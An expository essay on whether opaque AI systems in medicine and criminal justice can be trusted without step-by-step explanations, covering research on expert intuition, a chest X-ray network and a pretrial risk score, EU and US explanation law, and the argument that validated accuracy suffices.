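# Trusting AI Decisions That Cannot Be Explained Step by Step: Explanation in Medicine and Law

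## Intuitive decisions by people and by machines

Explainability is the extent to which a person can find out why an AI system gave the answer it gave. Many of the most accurate systems have very little explainability. Such a system takes in an X-ray, a medical record or the file of a person under arrest, and returns a diagnosis or a number. Nobody, including its designers, can set out the steps in between in a form that another person could check. Doctors and judges are expected, by rule and by habit, to give reasons. A patient may ask why she needs an operation, and a defendant may ask why he has to wait for his trial in jail. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to supply such reasons for the decisions of AI systems. Its members and critics disagree about how far this can be done, and about whether a good enough record of right answers would do instead.

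Like AI systems, people make decisions they cannot explain. Some are very good, and psychologists have long studied when such decisions deserve trust. An intuitive decision is a judgment that someone reaches by recognising a pattern, without steps they can state.

### Intuition as recognition

The usual definition of intuition comes from the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. In his *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), a friend asks an expert cook how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules for such things and goes by intuition and experience. Simon thought she had stated the psychological theory of expertise rather well. A cue in the situation gives her access to information in memory, and that information is the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. People recognise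 a friend in the same way. They know at once who it is, but they do not know which features they relied on, and they could not describe the face well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

Simon applied this to doctors too. Symptoms bring to mind a diagnosis or a further test, and the diagnosis brings to mind a prognosis and treatments. He saw no conflict between this process and careful analysis. A chess master playing several weaker opponents at once hardly calculates ahead, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament.

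The best-known medical example concerns nurses in neonatal intensive care. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses who could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first describe how they did it. The researchers then asked them about particular incidents using cognitive task analysis, a kind of semi-structured interview meant to bring out the cues behind a judgment. Some of the cues they found had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for newcomers. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*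 (Militello, 1995) applied similar methods to another disease of newborns, necrotizing enterocolitis, and also found knowledge missing from the nursing texts of the time.

So a judgment can rest on real evidence even when the person who makes it cannot name that evidence. The list of cues drawn from the nurses' interviews is still a reconstruction. Kahneman and Klein write that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they decided as they did, and that interviews give a basis for inference. The evidence for the list is that it held up among other nurses elsewhere. Kahneman and Klein do not say how often the nurses raised a false alarm, which anyone deciding how far to rely on them would want to know.

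### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to the study of intuition from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and needed no other option. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt strongly that he got to know each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure of his judgments as before. He called this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity.

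After several years of looking for points of disagreement, the two settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The first is that the environment must contain valid cues, meaning things that someone could in principle identify and that have a stable relationship to what happens next, whether or not the expert knows what they are. Buildings about to collapse in a fire and infants about to fall ill very probably show early signs. Future share prices lack such cues, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect that information. Poker counts as a high-validity game even though luck affects each hand, because good play improves the odds.

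The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues through prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Practice with misleading feedback can do harm. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, and his hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

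That physician had every reason to feel sure of himself, but Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. Correct and baseless intuitions both come to mind as a single answer, and nothing in the experience distinguishes them. How sure people feel often depends on how consistent their information is, and repetitive evidence is consistent even when it is flimsy. It is safer to judge an intuition, one's own or someone else's, by whether the environment offers valid cues and whether the person has had the chance to learn them, both of which can be checked without relying on the person's confidence.

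The answers also differ from task to task within one profession. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein draw on, found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among psychiatrists, intelligence analysts and court judges. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper about using experts to evaluate AI systems, however, counts diagnosis and legal reasoning among the fields where important tasks "may meet" the two conditions. Perhaps both are right, since legal reasoning covers many tasks. A judge may be good at finding the precedent that governs a case without being good at predicting what a defendant will do if released.

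### A network that reads X-rays

Suppose a hospital runs chest X-rays through a neural network, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. If the number is above some threshold, the software flags the image for a radiologist. This is the first of two recurring examples.

To the network an image is a long list of brightness values, x₁ to xₙ. Each unit in its first layer multiplies these values by weights of its own, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function f, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

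a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more adjustable number. The outputs of the first layer become the inputs of the next, and so on through many layers until a single number p comes out.

The weights start out random, so at first p is useless. To train the network, a program runs it on images for which doctors have already established the diagnosis and measures how far off p is each time. A common measure of error for a patient who does have pneumonia is −log p. This is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1, so the error is much larger when the network is confidently wrong. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly that way. It repeats this for batch after batch of images. No one ever writes down what pneumonia looks like. Whatever the finished network has learned about the disease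 is spread across what may be millions of weights.

Like the nurses, these systems learn from many examples, with feedback on each, and then answer quickly without giving steps. Some developers now pursue this likeness on purpose. In *Bongard*, a company technical report that was not peer reviewed, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) cite Kahneman and Klein and describe a model built for what they call machine intuition. The user describes a situation and supplies a question and the possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without an explanation. On a public test of 23,900 decisions, it chose correctly 78% of the time, which placed it fourth among 61 systems. The last stage of its training used the outcomes of actions in simulated environments, and accuracy on a fixed set of such problems rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. This training roughly meets Kahneman and Klein's second condition.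 However, the uses in the report involve material such as contracts, incident logs and web pages, so the result does not bear directly on diagnosis or bail.

A model of this sort is opaque, meaning that anyone with access can inspect every weight and every sum and still not learn why it gave a particular output for a particular input. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, separate training opacity from inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the final weights. It arises because the weights are so sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order in which the images were presented. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the finished model turns a given input into a given output. Hatherley et al. attribute this to the model's size, because nobody can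 hold millions of weights in short-term memory.

Inference opacity and training opacity can each occur without the other. A chart of a million yes-or-no questions about a patient, with each branch drawn from a simple count of past records, would have only inference opacity. Anyone could recompute any one branch, but no reader could keep the whole chart in mind. A formula with five weights is the reverse case, because a doctor can follow it from input to output without knowing how a statistician arrived at the weights. A radiologist looking at a flagged image mostly faces inference opacity. Training opacity matters more to someone who wants to know which past patients shaped the result and whether they resembled the current patient.

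Secrecy is a different problem from being unable to explain a decision step by step. A company may refuse to show how a simple product works, and disclosure would fully solve that problem. But disclosing the X-ray network's weights would not help the radiologist understand how it reaches its decisions.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Calling a network's output intuitive describes how it looks from outside but reveals little about the mechanism. Simon himself modelled recognition with explicit rules, which he called productions, of the form "if this condition holds, then do that". Someone reading such a program could find the rule that had produced a diagnosis, whereas a trained network contains no list of rules to consult.

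Access also runs the other way round. Nobody could open up the nurses' brains and read off the cues, but the nurses could talk about the babies they remembered, and a patient interviewer got a long way with that. With the X-ray network every internal quantity is open to view and there is nobody to interview. (Language models do write out reasoning when asked, though whether that text reports what produced the answer is a question of its own.)

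Kahneman and Klein count it as a mark of real expertise to notice when a situation fits no familiar category. Good physicians notice this and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. A plain image classifier has no such second stage. If it was built to detect pneumonia, it will return a score even for a picture of a knee, unless its engineers have added a separate check for unsuitable images.

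Machines have one advantage over people, who often reach different conclusions when they see the same file twice: they are more consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that weighted the test's 11 scales to best reproduce that clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Since each formula was only a simplified copy of one clinician's habits, its advantage must have come from applying them the same way every time. A network with fixed weights has the same advantage, but it will also repeat a mistake just as consistently in every hospital that installs it.

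The network can also make mistakes that no nurse would make. In training, it learns to use any feature that helps predict the label. If the hospital with the sickest patients prints its own mark in the corner of its films, the mark predicts pneumonia, and the network may come to depend on it. A feature like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it, is called a shortcut. The network would still do well on new images from the same hospitals, but that success would be as misleading as the typhoid doctor's.

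### A score for release before trial

In the second recurring case, a criminal court judge has to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A program uses facts from the defendant's file, such as age, pending charges and missed hearings, to score the risk that he will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. The judge sees the score and makes the decision.

Bail decisions meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions less well than X-ray readings do. Lung disease leaves physical traces in an image, and later tests often show whether a reading was right. A defendant's behavior over the next few months depends on much that isn't in the file. The feedback is also one-sided, because a judge may find out that releasing someone was a mistake but never that a person they jailed would have appeared in court.

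This does not mean the judge should ignore the score. Kahneman and Klein do not discuss pretrial release, but they recommend replacing loan officers with an algorithm because few borrowers default and the signs are weak. People do worst against formulas when cues are weak and uncertain, because a formula can detect a faint regularity and apply it consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the humans were better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The mechanical method had a large advantage on some tasks, including juvenile delinquency. But the formulas in those studies were still often wrong, though less often than the clinicians, and a lower error rate is only a modest justification to give a defendant who is about to lose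 his job because he is in jail.

According to Kahneman and Klein, an algorithm also has requirements, including a reliable and measurable outcome. This requirement is hard to meet in the release case. Court records show arrests, which are an imperfect guide to crimes, and contain nothing about how people in jail would have behaved if released. A score fitted to those records therefore lacks the same feedback that the judge lacks.

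Unlike the X-ray network, a release score can be very simple. An invented example gives two points for each missed hearing in the past two years, one point for a pending charge, and one point for being under 23. A 21-year-old with one missed hearing and a pending charge scores four. He can redo the sum and see that he would have scored two without the missed hearing. This is an interpretable model, which means its form is simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from input to output. A court could also buy a network that uses hundreds of facts about each defendant, but its score would be as opaque as the X-ray reading.

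### Cause, story and reason

Even with the simple score, following the arithmetic does not settle whether a court should count a defendant's youth against him. Someone who asks "Why?" may want to know what produced an answer or what makes it right, and much of the argument over explainable AI comes from confusing these two questions.

A hypothetical patient shows how the cause of a decision, the explanation given for it and the evidence that it is correct can all differ. The X-ray network gives her a score of 0.93 for pneumonia, and the software flags the image. The score is high because of the hospital's mark in the corner of the film. A second program, meant to colour in the parts of the image that mattered most, colours a hazy patch at the base of the left lung, and the radiologist finds this entirely convincing. The patient does have pneumonia. She has a fever and a cough, and a laboratory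 has grown the bacteria from her sputum.

The coloured patch is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. Hatherley and colleagues describe the common kind as an approximation of the model, derived from its record of inputs and outputs. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. The patch is not faithful, because a faithful explanation would have pointed to the mark. It is plausible, which means that it sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The fever and the laboratory result are a justification rather than an explanation of the output. They give a reason why the decision to treat her is right, and that reason would be just as good without the network.

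The confusion does not harm this patient, who needs antibiotics and gets them. The next patient from the same hospital has the same mark on his film, but his lungs are healthy apart from some harmless scarring. The software flags him too, the second program colours in the scar, and the radiologist makes a mistake partly because the explanation is plausible. A faithful explanation would have given no reason to treat either patient, but the hospital's engineers could have learned from it what to repair.

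People produce the same mixture. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who rejects an improvement to the firm's technical systems, citing a lack of budget, when he is actually worried about what the change would do to his own role. If there really is no money, he has given a good justification. But as they point out, it is a poor guide to action, because finding the money would not change his decision. Similarly, the radiologist who thinks the hazy patch explains the number will expect it to drop when the first patient recovers and the patch clears, but it may hardly move, because the next film carries the same mark.

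## What the law requires to be explained

The radiologist, the patient, the judge and the defendant each have some legal claim to a different explanation. A radiologist may be entitled to enough information to use the software properly, while a defendant may be entitled only to the judge's reasons, with no information about the score. An opaque model can satisfy more of these laws than the word "explanation" suggests.

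### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use health data.

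It is hard to contest a decision without knowing something about it, so Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding on its own.

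The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *SCHUFA Holding*, a 2023 case on credit scoring, that a score can itself be an automated decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. In such cases, a company that only sells scores can no longer argue that its customers make the decisions.

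Medical software often falls outside these rules. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found that many arguments for explainability confuse using an unexplainable tool with automated decision-making. A radiologist who examines each flagged film and reaches her own view has made the decision herself. If a clinic sent home every patient with a low score without anyone looking at the films, Article 22 would very likely apply. It is less clear whether it applies when a radiologist looks at every film but almost always follows the score, since *SCHUFA* was about contracts.

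The release score generally falls outside the GDPR too, because a separate EU directive (2016/680) governs personal data in criminal proceedings. Article 11 of that directive prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. When a judge makes the decision with the score in front of her, a human is already involved.

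### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the CJEU in 2025, is the leading case on what a controller must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic of the assessment. The company had already given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected the rest. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the company had done enough, so CK received nothing more.

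CK then went to court herself to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. If the court was right, the "equal weighting" explanation was not faithful, because it did not describe the calculation that led to the refusal.

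The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

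In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how.

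Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant to let CK use her right to contest the decision, and she cannot use that right properly if she does not understand what led to it. A formula might help her expert, but it would not help most customers understand the decision.

Under the ruling, a controller cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the operations behind it are too complex. But the ruling also offers controllers a fairly easy way to comply. The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. A company can obtain one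 from a network with millions of weights by changing an entry and running the network again.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 0.50 and its network gives an applicant 0.41. The lender adds two years to the time she has lived at her address, changes nothing else, and gets 0.53. It can truthfully tell her that two more years there would have changed the decision. This explanation is faithful, because the network did produce both scores, but it is incomplete. A different job might have helped her just as much, and she will not learn whether her age also lowered her score. National courts will have to decide whether one such statement describes the "principles actually applied". The method also suits a credit file better than an X-ray, since a change to a few thousand brightness values would mean nothing to a patient.

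The CJEU held that a controller who thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or somebody else's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not permit a general rule, like the one in Austrian law, against access that would endanger a trade secret. CK might therefore never see the formula herself, but a judge could compare it with what the company had told her.

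The EU may yet amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would have affected the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text from the member states appears to drop this change. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members have agreed their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Article 22 therefore had not changed by 21 October 2026.

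### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes further duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and would very likely cover a release score. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An X-ray network would normally count as high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

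Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers, such as the hospitals or courts that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. "Where applicable", these must describe any ability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system in use be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override it.

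An opaque network can probably meet both requirements. A radiologist can interpret a score of 0.93 if she knows how often patients with that score turn out to have pneumonia in hospitals like hers, even if she doesn't know why this particular film scored 0.93. On a stricter view, a person who can see no grounds for a score has not really interpreted it and has little basis for deciding whether to override it. The words "where applicable" favour the lenient view, because they allow for systems that cannot help to explain their output.

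Only Article 86 of the AI Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation. In the Commission's current text, on the Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer takes based on an Annex III system's output. The decision must have legal effects for the person, or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They may then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law may make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

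Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a defendant could use it even though a judge made the final decision. Patients have less protection because Article 86 applies to systems listed in Annex III, such as those for emergency triage, but not to those covered by Annex I. A patient whose doctor relies on an ordinary diagnostic network has no right to an explanation under this article.

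A judge could comply with Article 86 while using an opaque model if she had her own reasons for the decision. She could tell the defendant that she had considered a high score from a program that uses court records, but that his two missed hearings mattered more to her. If she had simply followed the score, the main elements of the decision would lie inside the model and she would have almost nothing to tell him. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

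It is uncertain whether Article 86 applies yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still lists 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. On that basis, people can already use Article 86.

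However, Article 86 seems to apply only from December 2027, though a court might disagree. It concerns high-risk systems only, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. One could argue that Article 86 can apply earlier because the list in Annex III is already available, but this is harder to reconcile with the amended Article 111. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act will in general cover its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If Article 86 applied earlier, a defendant could have a right to an explanation of an existing score in 2026 and lose it in December 2027, which would be odd.

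### Software that advises American doctors

In the United States, the main legal test of explainability in medicine determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exclusion, software that advises health professionals must enable them to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and it must not be intended as their primary basis for diagnosing or treating a patient.

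A program might recommend an antibiotic based on a patient's age, allergies and kidney function, and cite the treatment guideline it followed. The program could pass the legal test because a doctor can look up the guideline and check that it fits the patient. A network trained on thousands of past records might recommend the same drug but show the doctor only the recommendation. It would fail however accurate it was, because she could not check the basis for the recommendation.

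The X-ray network cannot qualify for the exclusion, which does not cover software that analyses medical images, whether or not a doctor can review the basis for its results. The network's maker must therefore go through FDA review, typically by showing that the product is safe and effective or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The maker does not have to show why the network gives each patient a particular score. By 2025 the FDA's public list contained more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology. Software that fails the test of independent review is not illegal, but the FDA has to examine the evidence for it because the doctor cannot.

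The statute does not define the "basis" of a recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA recommended that developers describe the software's purpose, the patients it is for, the information it needs, the logic of the algorithm in plain language, and the data behind it. It also recommended that they report the results of validation, which tests the software's accuracy on cases it has not seen, in the intended setting and for the intended use, and that they point out relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing data. Most of these items describe the system as a whole, so a developer could supply them for an opaque network without the doctor learning why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. But the statute refers to the basis for the recommendations themselves, so good documentation alone may not be enough.

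The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a set of options. Under the revision, the FDA generally does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions, which still include independent review. FDA guidance sets out the agency's current thinking and does not bind courts or companies.

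### What a patient must hear before consenting

Informed consent in the United States is mostly a matter of state law. Some states require a doctor to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision, a standard that became well known through *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 federal appeals court ruling. Others require what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Under either standard, the discussion normally covers the patient's condition, the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives. The doctor does not normally have to explain how she reached the diagnosis.

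The doctor must therefore tell the patient with pneumonia about the antibiotics and their side effects. Neither standard clearly requires the doctor to mention the network, let alone explain its score. The case for disclosure is stronger if the doctor relies on little else, or knows that the network makes more mistakes with patients like her, because a reasonable patient might well want to know either fact before agreeing to treatment. Even then, the doctor would be telling her how reliable the evidence is, which doesn't require access to the model's steps.

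Blackman and Veerapen describe the wider dispute in similar terms. One side thinks consent requires understanding the underlying mechanism, and the other thinks it requires understanding the likely benefits and harms. They compare opaque tools with diagnoses that doctors already make without a full explanation. Doctors call a disease idiopathic when they do not know its cause, and they reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. Patients consent to treatment in these cases too. The comparison is fair as far as the patient's choice goes, but a doctor who makes a diagnosis by exclusion can at least tell the patient what she ruled out and how.

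Some states also require health care providers to tell patients when they use AI. In Texas, a law in effect since September 2025 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, and another, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to disclose their use of AI in health care services or treatment. Providers can give this notice even when they cannot explain how the system reached its output.

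### Judges' reasons and secret scores

Judges have long had to give reasons. Under US federal law, a judge who orders detention before trial must issue written findings of fact and a written statement of the reasons. The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to give relevant and sufficient reasons for keeping someone in custody. Most American defendants appear in state courts, where the rules vary. In New Jersey, which uses a risk assessment in its bail system, a judge who sets release conditions contrary to the assessment's recommendation must explain why in the release order. That provision does not require an explanation from a judge who follows the recommendation, so a busy judge has some incentive to follow it.

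A statement of reasons justifies the order, and a judge can write one without understanding the score. If a defendant has missed two hearings and has no fixed address, those facts may support detention whatever the program calculated. But the written reasons may not reveal how far the score influenced the judge, who might have released the same defendant if the number had been lower. An appeal court can assess whether her reasons are good enough, but it cannot easily find out whether they were why she ordered detention.

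In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far a court may use a risk score when nobody in the courtroom can examine how it was calculated. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two offences after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge referred to the assessment when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because he could not challenge the scientific validity of the scores when the tool's maker, Northpointe, treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

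The court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check many of the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, but it did not require Northpointe to disclose how the tool combined them. It ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, that some studies have raised questions about their treatment of minority offenders, and that no one had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

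These warnings would be no harder to write for an opaque network, because they concern the system as a whole and would be almost the same for every defendant. The CJEU was much stricter about secrecy, requiring Dun & Bradstreet to let a court or authority see the information it wanted to protect. In *Loomis*, neither the defendant nor the judges saw the formula, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

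American rule-makers have since drafted Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would apply when a party offers machine output as evidence without an expert witness, if the same material from a witness would count as expert testimony. The party would have to meet the standard for experts, which includes sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule-makers published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. No court has to follow it yet, and on the ordinary timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

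Validation could do much to show that an opaque model's method is reliable. Showing that the model applied the method reliably in one case would be harder, because a model with high average accuracy may still have used a shortcut in the case before the court. The draft would not help the defendant awaiting trial anyway, because the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to bail and sentencing.

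| Rule | Recipient | Required content | Decision or system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as interpreted in 2025 | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in plain language | Both |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Person subject to a solely automated decision under a contract or by consent | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Decision |
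| AI Act Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployer, such as a hospital or court | Instructions, accuracy, limitations and help with interpreting output | System |
| AI Act Article 14 (same dates) | People overseeing the system | Means to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | Both |
| AI Act Article 86 (starting date uncertain) | Person affected by a decision based on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Decision |
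| US Cures Act test (2016) | Health professional | The basis of each recommendation, open to independent review; otherwise FDA control may apply | Decision; FDA guidance adds facts about the system |
| US informed consent (state law) | Patient | Condition, treatment, risks and alternatives; usually nothing about how the doctor reached the diagnosis | Decision about treatment |
| Texas notice laws (2025 and 2026) | Patient | The fact that the practitioner or provider uses AI | Use of the system |
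| US federal bail statute | Defendant and any appeal court | Written findings and reasons for detention | Decision |
| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) | Sentencing judge, through the warnings; defendant, through the judge's reasons | Warnings about the score, and independent reasons for the sentence | Both |
| Draft US evidence rule 707 (not in force) | Trial judge | Proof of sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application | Both |

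## The view that proven reliability is enough

A developer can meet many of these legal duties with evidence about how well a system performs in general. Several philosophers think such evidence is also enough to morally justify a doctor's reliance on an opaque model. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. It allows a clinician to use a model's output once the model has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests required of drugs and medical devices. The rival Explanation View also requires a post-hoc explanation that lets the clinician understand why the model gave this output for this patient.

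### The argument from medical practice

The philosopher Alex John London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, called the neglect of accurate algorithms in medicine a "potentially lethal hubris". He made the fuller case in a 2019 essay, which Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, discusses alongside similar arguments by other philosophers. The case has three premises:

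1. Doctors already rely, reasonably, on treatments whose workings nobody understands.
2. Theories that seemed to explain why a treatment would work have often been wrong, and patients have suffered when doctors trusted the theory without testing it.
3. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can follow it will miss more illness or raise more false alarms.

If all three are true, hospitals should choose models by their tested accuracy, and a general rule that medical AI must be explainable would harm patients.

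The history of drugs supports the first premise. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until the 1970s. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood since the middle of the twentieth century, and how it does so is still uncertain. Patients take these drugs because trials and long experience show that they help. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument, since it asks medicine to judge AI by the standards of evidence it applies to everything else. (Whether people wrongly hold machines to a higher standard than doctors is a further dispute.)

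The standard example of a harmful theory is the one behind radical mastectomy. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes. They reasoned that the more tissue they took out, the less likely the cancer was to return. Any patient could follow this reasoning, but clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. Similarly, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent the disease. They stopped the trial early because more people were getting lung cancer and dying in the treated group than in the control group.

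These cases show that a convincing reason cannot replace a test, but a reason may still be useful once a model has passed its tests. Many people who want explanations want them in addition to validation.

Simple arithmetic shows what is at stake in the third premise. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 1%, or 100 people, are ill. An opaque model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of those who are ill, so it misses 10 people. A simpler model has a sensitivity of 85% and misses 15. The number of extra misses is

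N × p × (s₁ − s₂) = 10,000 × 0.01 × (0.90 − 0.85) = 5

where N is the number screened, p the share who are ill, and s₁ and s₂ the two sensitivities. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, matters too. With 9,900 healthy people, each percentage point of lost specificity means 99 more false alarms. A hospital that chose the simpler model would have to tell five patients that it missed their illness so that its staff could follow the model's reasoning.

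The calculation assumes that the simpler model is less accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and defenders of interpretable models say there usually isn't one. The calculation also assumes that doctors follow the better advice, which they often don't.

### Computational reliabilism

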